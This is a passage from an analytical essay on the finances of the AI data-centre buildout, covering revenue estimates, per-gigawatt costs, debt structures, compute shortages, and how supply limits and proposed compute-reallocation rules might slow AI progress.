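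$$R = \frac{I}{k} = \frac{\$1.5\text{ trillion}}{0.25} = \$6\text{ trillion}$$

Bain also estimated where revenue could come from:

| Source of revenue | Bain's estimate for 2031 ($ billion a year) |
|---|---|
| Existing products for businesses | 1,000 to 1,400 |
| Existing products for consumers | 200 to 400 |
| Chatbots that carry advertising and replace much of web search | 100 to 200 or more |
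| Self-driving vehicles, drones and industrial automation | 400 |
| Robots, simulations and virtual copies of machines | 900 |

The existing products account for the $1.2 trillion to $1.8 trillion that Dina quoted against Hotard. Even with the highest figure in every row, the total is $3.3 trillion, which leaves $2.7 trillion for products that nobody sells yet. Bain's examples of these include AI-driven drug discovery and new battery materials.

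The revenue needed depends heavily on the 25% ratio. If the industry could sustain capital spending at 50% of revenue, it would need only $3 trillion. The revenue needed depends just as much on the spending forecast, which Bain has changed drastically. A year earlier, Bain's *Technology Report* used the same ratio but expected investment of $500 billion a year, which required $2 trillion of revenue. Bain's *$2 trillion in new revenue needed to fund AI’s scaling trend* (2025) put the shortfall in 2030 at $800 billion, so Bain could then account for about $1.2 trillion, including savings from AI. In one year, Bain tripled its estimate of the revenue AI needs, but it still estimates that existing products could earn only $1.2 to 1.8 trillion.

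Companies have not yet committed most of their spending for 2031, and they would cut it if the revenue failed to appear, so nobody would owe $6 trillion that year. The cuts would hurt suppliers such as Nokia, but the data centres already built would need much less than $6 trillion to pay for themselves.

*Here's how AI could pay for itself* (Kobie, 2026) quotes Bain's analysts as writing that "the infrastructure is being built ahead of the demand curve." They think AI would have to add about one percentage point to the world's yearly economic growth to fund it sustainably. World output is roughly $120 trillion, so five years of the extra growth would raise yearly output by about $6 trillion. AI companies would have to collect revenue equal to that entire increase. If their customers kept half the benefit, AI would have to add two points to growth, unless AI companies took much of their revenue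 from existing businesses such as web search.

### Van Nieuwerburgh's $10.3 trillion

In *Financing the AI Buildout*, a draft for the Brookings Papers on Economic Activity, Van Nieuwerburgh (2026) estimates that a campus with 200 MW of capacity costs $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per gigawatt. He expects American builders to complete 183 GW by 2032 and another 118 GW later. At that price, the 183 GW would cost $7.5 trillion. His total for 2025 to 2032 is higher because he assumes that costs rise by 4% a year and includes money spent by 2032 on projects finished afterwards. It comes to $10.3 trillion, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year.

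Van Nieuwerburgh said on a Brookings podcast that this share would still be about 3% even if AI raised real economic growth to 4% a year, according to 许 in *史上最大投资潮！AI基建年均达美国GDP的3.6%，是铁路时代1.6倍、互联网时代的3倍*.

The number of gigawatts matters far more. If companies built half as much, the total would fall to about $5.2 trillion and the share to 1.8%. In a March draft, Van Nieuwerburgh based his forecast on announced and planned projects, and developers announce many projects they never build. JLL expects only about 100 GW of new data centres worldwide between 2026 and 2030, and Bain expects nearly 150 GW.

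Van Nieuwerburgh compares the boom with earlier ones, but he has revised those figures too:

| American investment boom | Yearly share of GDP, March 2026 draft | Yearly share of GDP, podcast in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Railways | 2.4% | 2.2% |
| Highways | 1.6% | 1.1% |
| Telecoms and fibre | 0.8% | 1.1% |
| Electrification | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| AI (forecast to 2032) | 2.8% | 3.6% |

AI ranks first in both columns, but it is the only boom in the table that is still mostly in the future. Railway investment also passed 4% of GDP in some years, as he said on the podcast.

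### What one gigawatt has to earn

A one-gigawatt AI data centre has to earn roughly $10 billion a year if its chips last six years, and about $14 billion if they last three. These figures start from Van Nieuwerburgh's costs of $28 billion for computing equipment, $11 billion for the building and $2 billion for power infrastructure. The Wall Street firm Bernstein puts the cost of a gigawatt slightly lower, at $36 billion, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang puts it much higher, at $60 billion to $80 billion, according to EMSNow's *AI dreams crash into stark $7 trln reality*.

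If an owner spends $K$ on equipment that lasts $n$ years and wants a yearly return of $r$, the equipment has to bring in

$$A = K\,\frac{r}{1-(1+r)^{-n}}$$

each year. The table assumes a 10% return and a life of 15 years for the building and power infrastructure. It also assumes running costs of $1.5 billion a year. About a third of that is electricity, since a site that draws 850 MW on average would pay about $520 million a year at $70 per megawatt-hour. The rest covers staff, repairs, insurance and taxes.

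| Revenue needed per year ($ billion) | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Computing equipment | 6.4 | 11.3 |
| Building and power infrastructure | 1.7 | 1.7 |
| Running costs | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Total | 9.6 | 14.5 |

Halving the life of the chips raises the revenue the site needs by 50%. The return that investors demand matters less. With six-year chips, doubling that return from 6% to 12% raises the revenue needed from $8.5 billion to $10.2 billion a year.

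A gigawatt of Nvidia's GB300 systems contains about 420,000 processors, based on Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate of power per rack. The owner would have to charge $2.61 an hour for each processor if customers rented all of them all the time, or $3.73 if they rented them 70% of the time. If the chips lasted three years and customers rented them 70% of the time, the price would be $5.60.

Rents for Nvidia's Hopper processors, on sale since 2022, were still rising in late 2026, which supports the longer life. But old chips hold their value partly because new ones are scarce. If suppliers could deliver twice as many new processors, as Hotard's customers would like, rents for the old ones would probably fall and owners would retire them sooner. More supply may therefore make it harder for builders to recover what they have already spent.

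These totals cover only the data centre. An AI developer that rents it must also pay researchers and sales staff. If the developer spends half its revenue on computing, users have to pay about $19 billion a year for each gigawatt.

For Bain's 150 GW, the data centres alone would have to earn about $1.4 trillion a year if chips last six years, or $2.2 trillion if they last three. In the six-year case, users would have to pay about $2.9 trillion a year if computing again took half of developers' revenue. Bain's figure of $6 trillion is more than twice as high, mainly because Bain assumes that the industry will still be expanding quickly in 2031 and will spend only a quarter of its revenue on capital.

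### What AI earns now

The investor Tunguz estimates in *the 4 trillion dollar ai data center debt wave* that revenue would have to grow from roughly $150 billion today to $1.35 trillion in five years to support the boom. The world's AI chips already needed more than 20 GW of data centres in January 2026. At $9.6 billion per gigawatt, those data centres would have to earn more than $190 billion a year, and many more have opened since. Comparing that figure with today's $150 billion makes AI's finances look slightly worse than they are, because older sites cost less and companies such as Meta use many of their chips to choose advertisements, which brings in money they don't report as AI revenue.

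The leading developers' revenue has been growing quickly. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, wrote in January 2026 that its revenue had passed $20 billion a year, up from $6 billion the year before, and that it was using about 1.9 GW of computing. That is about $10.5 billion per gigawatt, which would cover the cost of the data centres in the six-year case but leave little for anything else. Anthropic said in February that its revenue had reached a yearly rate of $14 billion, after growing more than tenfold in each of the previous three years. Both companies' revenues are probably much higher now.

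Among the cloud companies, Tunguz puts yearly growth at 37% for Amazon's AWS, 43% for Microsoft's Azure and 82% for Google Cloud. Starting from his $150 billion, reaching the various targets by 2031 would take this much growth:

| Revenue in 2031 | Multiple of today's revenue | Growth needed per year |
|---|---|---|
| $1.2 trillion (Bain, existing products, low) | 8 | 52% |
| $1.8 trillion (Bain, existing products, high) | 12 | 64% |
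| $6 trillion (Bain, revenue needed) | 40 | 109% |

At Google Cloud's present growth rate of 82% a year, $150 billion would become about $3 trillion in five years. At AWS's rate, it would become about $720 billion. Large businesses rarely grow by 82% a year for long, but the slower growth rates also reflect many older cloud services that have little to do with AI.

Adding the cloud companies' AI revenue to the developers' would count some of the money twice. If a business pays OpenAI $100 and OpenAI pays $60 of it to Microsoft for computing, customers have spent only $100. Some of the cloud companies' growth also comes from developers spending money raised from investors, and that growth could stop if the investors lost patience.

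Bain's target of $6 trillion is also very large compared with what businesses now spend on technology. Tunguz puts world spending on business software at about $1.4 trillion a year and cites an estimate that all IT spending will reach $9 trillion in 2030. AI could hardly take two-thirds of that, so much of the $6 trillion would have to come from money now spent on wages, advertising, transport or manufacturing.

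### Would demand last three years without a new model?

Businesses could get a lot more out of today's models, as Hotard said, but that would probably not be enough to keep data centre construction growing at its present rate.

There is good evidence that businesses could make much more use of the AI they already have. In September 2025, Bain found that most companies were still experimenting with AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision. In November, a McKinsey survey found that 88% of organisations regularly used AI in at least one part of their business, but only about a third had begun to expand it across the company. Models have improved a lot since then, so the unused potential may have grown. Bain's *Technology Report 2026* argues that growth now depends on how quickly organisations can absorb AI as well as on how good the technology is.

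Filling the data centres is much harder. The IEA's satellite data imply that AI data centre capacity is doubling about every eleven months. At that rate, capacity would grow nearly tenfold in three years. If builders instead kept adding the same number of gigawatts each year, it would still grow about 2.5-fold.

A pause in new models would also free the computing capacity that developers now use to create them. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $7 billion on computing in 2024, of which about $2 billion was for running models for users. Suppose development now takes half of the industry's capacity. If developers stopped that work, users would have to consume five times as much computing as today to fill the data centres after three years of steady building, and nearly 20 times as much if building kept accelerating.

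AI use has grown that fast before. In spring 2025 Google's models were processing about 50 times as much text and other data as a year earlier. But the models improved greatly that year, and Google had added them to products that billions of people already used. Without better models, businesses would still find new uses, but competitors would have three years to catch up with the leaders and would push prices down. Lower prices increase use, though not always by enough to increase revenue. If prices fell by 80%, use would have to grow fivefold to keep revenue the same.

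Companies' spending also seems to depend on their hopes for better models. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) use investment data to estimate how much growth companies must expect from AI. In their scenarios, AI adds between 5 and 58 percentage points to total GDP growth by 2030 and reaches between 8% and 39% of the economy. The scenarios include a two-year period in which each year has a 50% chance of another large jump. The range is wide, but even its lower end would be a big change in a few years. Investors would surely lower their expectations if they learned that no better model would appear until 2030.

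AI can also be very useful without making its builders rich. In *bubbel trubbel*, a conversation with Krugman (2026), the economist Jared Bernstein called the boom "probably a bubble", although he expects AI to raise productivity significantly.

### How companies pay for the building

Until recently, the largest companies could pay for their data centres from the money their businesses brought in. Van Nieuwerburgh calculates that capital spending by Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle rose from about $97 billion in 2020 to over $400 billion in 2025. He expects it to pass $800 billion in 2026 and, for the first time, to exceed the cash their operations generate. *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin by Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026), also describes a shift from cash flow to debt.

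Companies can sell bonds in their own names, but investors then see the debt on the companies' balance sheets. Many now rent data centres from joint ventures that do the borrowing. Much of that money is private credit, meaning loans from investment funds instead of banks. Morgan Stanley expected outside investors to provide more than half of the $2.9 trillion that hyperscalers would need for extra computing between 2025 and 2028, including about $800 billion from private credit.

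Meta's Hyperion campus in Louisiana shows how such a deal works. Meta sold 80% of the project to the investment firm Blue Owl for about $2.5 billion. In October 2025 their joint venture borrowed $27 billion against the project, which was worth about $30 billion, so debt covered about 90% of its value. That is about $15 billion per gigawatt, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for buildings and power, which suggests that the $30 billion excludes most of the chips.

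Meta will rent the whole campus from 2029 under five consecutive four-year leases. It can leave at the end of any lease, but it has promised to make up the difference if the campus then sells for less than an agreed minimum. Meta will therefore owe more rent if it stays and may owe the guarantee if it leaves. In what Van Nieuwerburgh calls a "probability vacuum", it records neither obligation on its balance sheet for now, because neither is likely enough on its own to be recorded under American accounting rules.

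The joint venture pays 6.58% interest, at least one percentage point more than Meta would probably have paid on its own bonds. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates the extra cost at more than $5 billion over the life of the debt, and Meta pays it through higher rent. In return, Meta's reported debt stays low, which helps its credit rating and share price.

The rating agency Moody's found that hyperscalers had committed to about $970 billion of leases, of which $660 billion did not appear on their balance sheets. Accounting rules allow this, and the companies describe some of these leases in the notes to their accounts, but anyone who looks only at their reported debt will underestimate what they owe.

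Suppliers provide some of the money too. When Nvidia invests in an AI developer that then rents Nvidia's processors from a cloud company, the cloud company reports revenue and may order more processors. The investment lets the developer start before it has enough customers, but if the developer fails, Nvidia loses both its investment and a customer.

### Who would lose money?

The hyperscalers' shareholders would lose first if AI revenue fell short of expectations, because the companies have mostly bought the chips with their own money, and chips lose value faster than buildings. Van Nieuwerburgh expects companies to pass more of that risk to outside investors by borrowing against the chips or leasing them. In October 2026, a ServerNews headline reported that Amazon would transfer $8 billion of AI chips to investors and immediately rent them back.

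Losses on buildings would depend on each contract. If debt is 90% of a project's value, a 10% fall in value wipes out the owners' stake, and lenders bear any further losses. At Hyperion, Meta's guarantee protects lenders as long as Meta can pay. Lenders to a smaller company may have only a half-empty building to sell, when other owners are selling too.

Leading developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic have no public credit rating and get much of their computing through hyperscalers. If a developer could not pay, the hyperscaler would still owe rent on the data centres it leases. It might then move its remaining work into buildings it owns and let its leases expire.

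Banks could lose money as well. On the podcast, Van Nieuwerburgh gave a preliminary count of about $1.4 trillion of debt in such structures, with banks holding roughly half. He did not call AI a bubble and thought it too early to say that the debt threatened the financial system. Similar vehicles before the 2008 financial crisis had to renew short-term loans constantly, whereas Hyperion's debt lasts until 2049, so its lenders cannot suddenly demand their money back. But nobody can say exactly which insurers, pension funds and banks would bear the losses, because there is no public record of each project's full chain from tenant to final lender.

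### Could money become the binding constraint?

Money would probably run short if Hotard's customers tried to build twice as fast at today's prices. The five hyperscalers would have had to spend more than $1.6 trillion in 2026 instead of more than $800 billion. Their operations generate less cash than they are already spending, so they would have needed over $800 billion from outside that year. Funds that lend directly to companies or invest in infrastructure had nearly $700 billion of committed capital in total, according to The Daily Star's *AI dreams crash into stark $7tn reality*. The same column cites forecasts of about $50 billion a year from bonds backed by AI facilities, and $150 billion through 2030 from riskier corporate bonds and loans.

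The bill would be smaller if doubling the supply of memory brought its price down. Hyperscalers could help pay it by selling more of their own bonds, spending their savings or stopping share buybacks. Investors can also supply more money quickly if they like the terms, whereas a memory fab takes years to build.

Lenders may want better terms, however. Brown (2026) reports in *AI's never-before-seen capital grab* that the boom is already putting pressure on capital markets. A Council on Foreign Relations podcast from August 2026, *Could the AI Debt Problem Create the Next Financial Crisis?*, links AI borrowing to a rise in the interest that the American government pays. Higher rates alone would add fairly little to the revenue that each gigawatt needs. It would matter much more if lenders began to doubt that tenants would still want the buildings, because lenders might then refuse to lend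 at any reasonable rate.

Lack of money already limits what weaker companies can build. Nvidia agreed in August to guarantee leases for customers whose credit was too poor to get them otherwise, so these customers needed financial backing as well as memory and electricity to get a working data centre.

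## What do the supply limits change for AI progress?

Supply limits slow AI progress, but probably by less than they slow construction. Developers can use their processors more efficiently by improving their algorithms, and the leading developers can also take a bigger share of the world's supply. So far, users have felt the shortage most, through usage limits and cancelled products. The effect on research is harder to see because companies don't publish which experiments they were unable to run.

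### Which uses give way first

AI developers use computing power for research, which includes training new models and testing better ways to train them, and for running finished models for users. At some companies, research uses more. Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on computing for research in 2025 and $2.7 billion on running its models, according to Voronoi's *The Costs of AI Companies*, which puts research at about 60% of the total. Lennart Heim, a researcher who specialises in computing power, gave a similar figure for the industry in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*.

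In late March 2026, some heavy users of Anthropic's Claude reached their five-hour usage limits in 20 minutes. Anthropic told subscribers that they would reach their limits sooner at peak hours, and it stopped some outside tools from drawing on flat-rate subscriptions. OpenAI began closing its video generator, Sora, while demand for its coding assistant surged. OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company was passing up opportunities because it lacked processing power, and Amazon said that "capacity constraints" had limited its growth, according to *The AI Supply Crunch Is Here*. In June, *Google is rationing Gemini access to Meta* (Constantin, 2026) reported that Google had limited Meta's use of its Gemini models because it did not have enough capacity.

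Flat-rate subscribers are an obvious group to limit. Heim explains that a subscriber who uses a model ten times as much costs the developer roughly ten times as much but pays the same monthly fee. He thinks developers would rather limit use than raise prices. Companies that rent out processors have been more willing to raise them, and their hourly prices rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

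Training can often wait a few hours. Anthropic schedules it around peak hours to reduce costs, according to Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026). A developer that did this well could serve more users during the day while giving up little research. But if users need more processors around the clock, the developer has to cut research or turn customers away.

In May 2026, demand for AI output was growing about tenfold a year and the capacity to produce it about 3.4-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026). At those rates, a fivefold surplus of capacity would disappear in about a year and a half. Epoch AI expected that customers who could afford the best models would keep using them, while everyday users would move to smaller, cheaper ones.

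By November the shortage had eased in places. Anthropic was handing back rented chips, and SpaceX had cut its rents for Nvidia's Blackwell processors by nearly 30%, according to *SpaceX, the First Canary in the AI Chip Rental Mine* (Parekh, 2026). The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don't Need* cites brokers who said some AI start-ups were quietly trying to pass on rented servers to others. Nvidia was still reporting rising rents that month, and SpaceX's prices may have been unusually high before the cut. But some developers who ordered during the shortage evidently took more than they needed.

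### How better algorithms stretch the supply

Researchers often measure progress in effective computing power, which is the physical amount multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

$$E = A \times C$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations a developer uses to train a model, and $A$ is how much more each operation achieves than it did with some earlier method. Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that developers in 2019 needed 44 times fewer operations than in 2012 to train an image classifier to the same accuracy. They also observed that gains from hardware and algorithms multiply.

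*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines the scores of 179 recent models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. It estimates that the number of training operations needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold a year. On this scale, multiplying effective computing power by a factor $x$ adds $0.168 \ln x$ units. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.

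With sixfold algorithmic gains, different rates of physical growth would have these effects:

| Yearly growth in physical computing power | Yearly growth in effective computing power | Effective growth over two years | Capability gained per year (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6× | 36× | 0.30 |
| 2× | 12× | 144× | 0.42 |
| 3× | 18× | 324× | 0.49 |
| 4× | 24× | 576× | 0.53 |

If shortages reduced the growth of physical computing power from fourfold to twofold a year, then after two years a developer would have a quarter of the effective computing power it expected. But capability would grow only about 22% more slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of effective computing power.

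The same formula suggests that Hotard's "2x" would add roughly two and a half months of progress at the recent rate. This assumes that developers suddenly had twice the computing power and put all of it into larger training runs, which would improve their models by about 0.12 units.

These figures are very uncertain. Ho and colleagues had enough data on only three families of models, all from Meta, and their estimates of the yearly efficiency gain ranged from no gain to fiftyfold. The table also assumes that algorithms keep improving at the same rate when physical computing power stops growing.

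### Do algorithms improve without more computing power?

Recent Claude models are good evidence that algorithms are important. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated recent gains in capability. He reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations.

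Training a model with 10²⁶ operations takes a small part of the world's supply of processors. About 32,000 H100s running at 40% of their rated speed could do it in three months, and the world has the equivalent of more than 15 million. A site for those 32,000 would need about 45 MW, slightly less than either of the two empty data centres in Santa Clara. Shortages of memory and power can hardly stop a leading developer from training one such model.

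Experiments need much more computing power than the final run. Kaplan also calls computing power "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. This is consistent with his claim about algorithms if researchers need many trial runs to find an algorithm that lets the final run use little computing power.

Researchers disagree about how much computing power those trials need. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, estimated how much developers had used to create 36 innovations found in two large models, Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. Among the innovations that took significant computing power, the amount needed doubled each year. But many needed little, and Barnett concluded that limits on computing power alone would be unlikely to slow algorithmic progress dramatically. The study covers only the first stage of training, in which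 a model learns to predict text.

AI progress also depends on data. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models with the public methods and public data of each year from 2019 to 2025. Over that period, better data made training 12 times more efficient, and better model designs made it 3.7 times more efficient. The combined gain is 44-fold in six years, or less than twofold a year, far below the sixfold estimate.

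One reason for the difference may be that Patel and Han used at most 10¹⁹ operations per model. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many algorithmic improvements help little in small training runs and a lot in large ones. To the extent that this is true, a developer that cannot train larger models also gets less from new algorithms, so a supply limit would slow both factors in the formula.

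Other evidence suggests that computing power matters for AI progress. In October 2026, Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon scored above the company's usual trend, which the company attributed to more computing power and organisational investment, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The company did not say how much each contributed.

Anthropic may be the most closely studied case. AP (2026) reported that the nonprofit evaluator METR found the company was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR considered most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), so outsiders cannot fully check the estimate.

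METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI doing research work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, puts AI's share below 50%, because a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more processors. Tadepalli uses a model in which the pace of software progress depends on research labour $L$, human or AI, and computing power for research $K$:

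$$\text{pace} \propto L^{0.55} K^{0.45}$$

With the same labour, doubling computing power would raise the pace of AI progress by about 37%, and quadrupling it would raise the pace by about 87%. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that the company's total spending on computing has been growing fourfold a year and reached nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If its research computing grew as fast, that alone could have nearly doubled the pace in a year, provided that new ideas had not become harder to find.

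So algorithms probably contribute more than hardware to each new model, and developers would probably find better algorithms more slowly with fewer processors. If so, a supply limit would have a larger effect than the table above shows, but the effect would take longer to appear.

### Forecasts for a slowdown

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) estimates how much slower growth in computing power could delay AI progress. It measures progress by METR's "time horizon", the time humans need for software tasks that AI agents complete successfully half the time. The time horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, while OpenAI's computing power for research grew at a steady rate.

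Their model assumes that the time horizon depends on effective computing power, and that algorithms improve only as fast as growing computing power for experiments allows. It follows that

$$g_{\text{horizon}} = c \times g_{\text{computing}}$$

where each $g$ is a continuous growth rate and $c$ is a constant estimated from past data. If computing power grows twofold a year instead of fourfold, its continuous growth rate halves, and so does that of the time horizon. The time horizon then doubles every 14 months instead of every seven. In the table based on Ho and colleagues, the same slowdown reduced progress by only 22%, because algorithms kept improving regardless.

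Whitfill and colleagues combined their model with OpenAI's own spending forecasts, as reported in September 2025, which implied that its computing power would grow more slowly from about 2028:

| Milestone | Delay compared with the old trend |
|---|---|
| Month-long tasks, half completed | 4 years (2033 instead of 2029) |
| Month-long tasks, 80% completed | 7 years |
| Week-long tasks, half completed | 2 years |
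| Week-long tasks, half completed, if extra computing power helps less and less | 7 years |

Harder milestones slip further because AI would reach more of the way to them after the slowdown began.

The most doubtful assumption is that researchers' labour does not limit algorithmic progress. When Whitfill and colleagues added human researchers to the model, halving the growth of computing power still reduced progress by about 45%. But they did not allow for AI systems taking over much of the research, which METR found was happening at Anthropic. If AI researchers can find better algorithms with few experiments, the delays would be much shorter. OpenAI's spending plans have also changed since 2025, so the dates are less useful than the method.

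An industry-wide shortage might not slow the leading AI companies for some time. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used only about 15 to 20% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. If their computing power grew fourfold a year while the world's grew threefold, they could double their share in about two and a half years and reach roughly 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as total supply. Until then, the shortage would mostly hold back the companies they outbid.

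### More time for safety work and regulation?

Some people inside the industry want AI to advance more slowly. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown, according to *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026). A shortage of memory or power slows developers without any agreement, including those who would never sign one. But a shortage also has serious drawbacks for people who want more time.

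Nobody can choose when the shortage ends. In May 2026, Anthropic agreed to rent xAI's whole Colossus 1 data centre, with 220,000 processors and 300 MW of power available within a month. Anthropic doubled the five-hour limits for its coding tool on paid plans, according to *Anthropic’s growth is outrunning its compute*. A regulator who had expected Anthropic to be short of processors for another year would have had a few weeks' notice. New memory chip factories could ease the shortage for many developers at once around 2028.

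Scarcity also favours companies that already have processors. Heim told Scientific American that even if OpenAI stopped making good models, its computing power would still give it "a ton of power". A smaller developer may have better ideas but no way to test them at scale. Regulators might find a few large companies easier to supervise, but those companies would have more influence over the rules.

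Safety researchers need processors too. Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research computing in one week of July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. If a shortage reduced all research by the same proportion, safety researchers would have more time but get less done each month.

A deliberate limit could avoid some of these problems. Anthropic calls computing power "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research and a possible way to slow it, Wheatley reports. Tadepalli thinks the evidence from Anthropic favours rules that restrict computing power for research. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose that developers move processors from improving AI to serving customers. Companies would log what their processors do and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, and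 outside auditors would check them. In a hypothetical example, the share of a company's computing power used for research that makes AI more capable falls from 66% to 20%, while the share used for serving customers rises to 51%.

In Tadepalli's model, that cut would slow software progress by about 42% if research labour stayed the same. But the amount of computing power allowed under a fixed percentage limit grows with the company's total. If that total quadrupled every year, 20% of it would provide as much computing power as the original 66% after about ten months. If supply limits held growth to a doubling each year, that would take about 21 months. Scarce memory and electricity would therefore keep such an agreement effective for longer, but anyone relying on a percentage limit would still have to tighten it as new data centres opened.

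Cheating could also undermine the plan. Dean and Larsen warn that a company might label capability research as something else or use unreported processors. They think stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%.

Kaplan's figures raise a harder problem for agreements that monitor only the largest computing clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the LessWrong forum, backslashN (2026) argues that if developers can train a frontier model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, a much smaller cluster might soon be enough to build a dangerous one. Another user replied that Kaplan's figure covers most of Anthropic's 2026 models, and that the strongest may have needed more. Even so, the number of operations needed for a given capability keeps falling, so a threshold that catches every frontier model today would miss equally capable models later.

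American restrictions on Chinese companies' use of advanced processors outside China could delay Z.AI's next model, GLM-5.5, from November 2026 into 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Limits on Advanced AI Computing Could Delay Z.AI and Moonshot*. Parekh expects the same restrictions to free some processors for American developers in the short term. Limiting one group of companies may therefore speed up its competitors and do little to slow AI progress overall.
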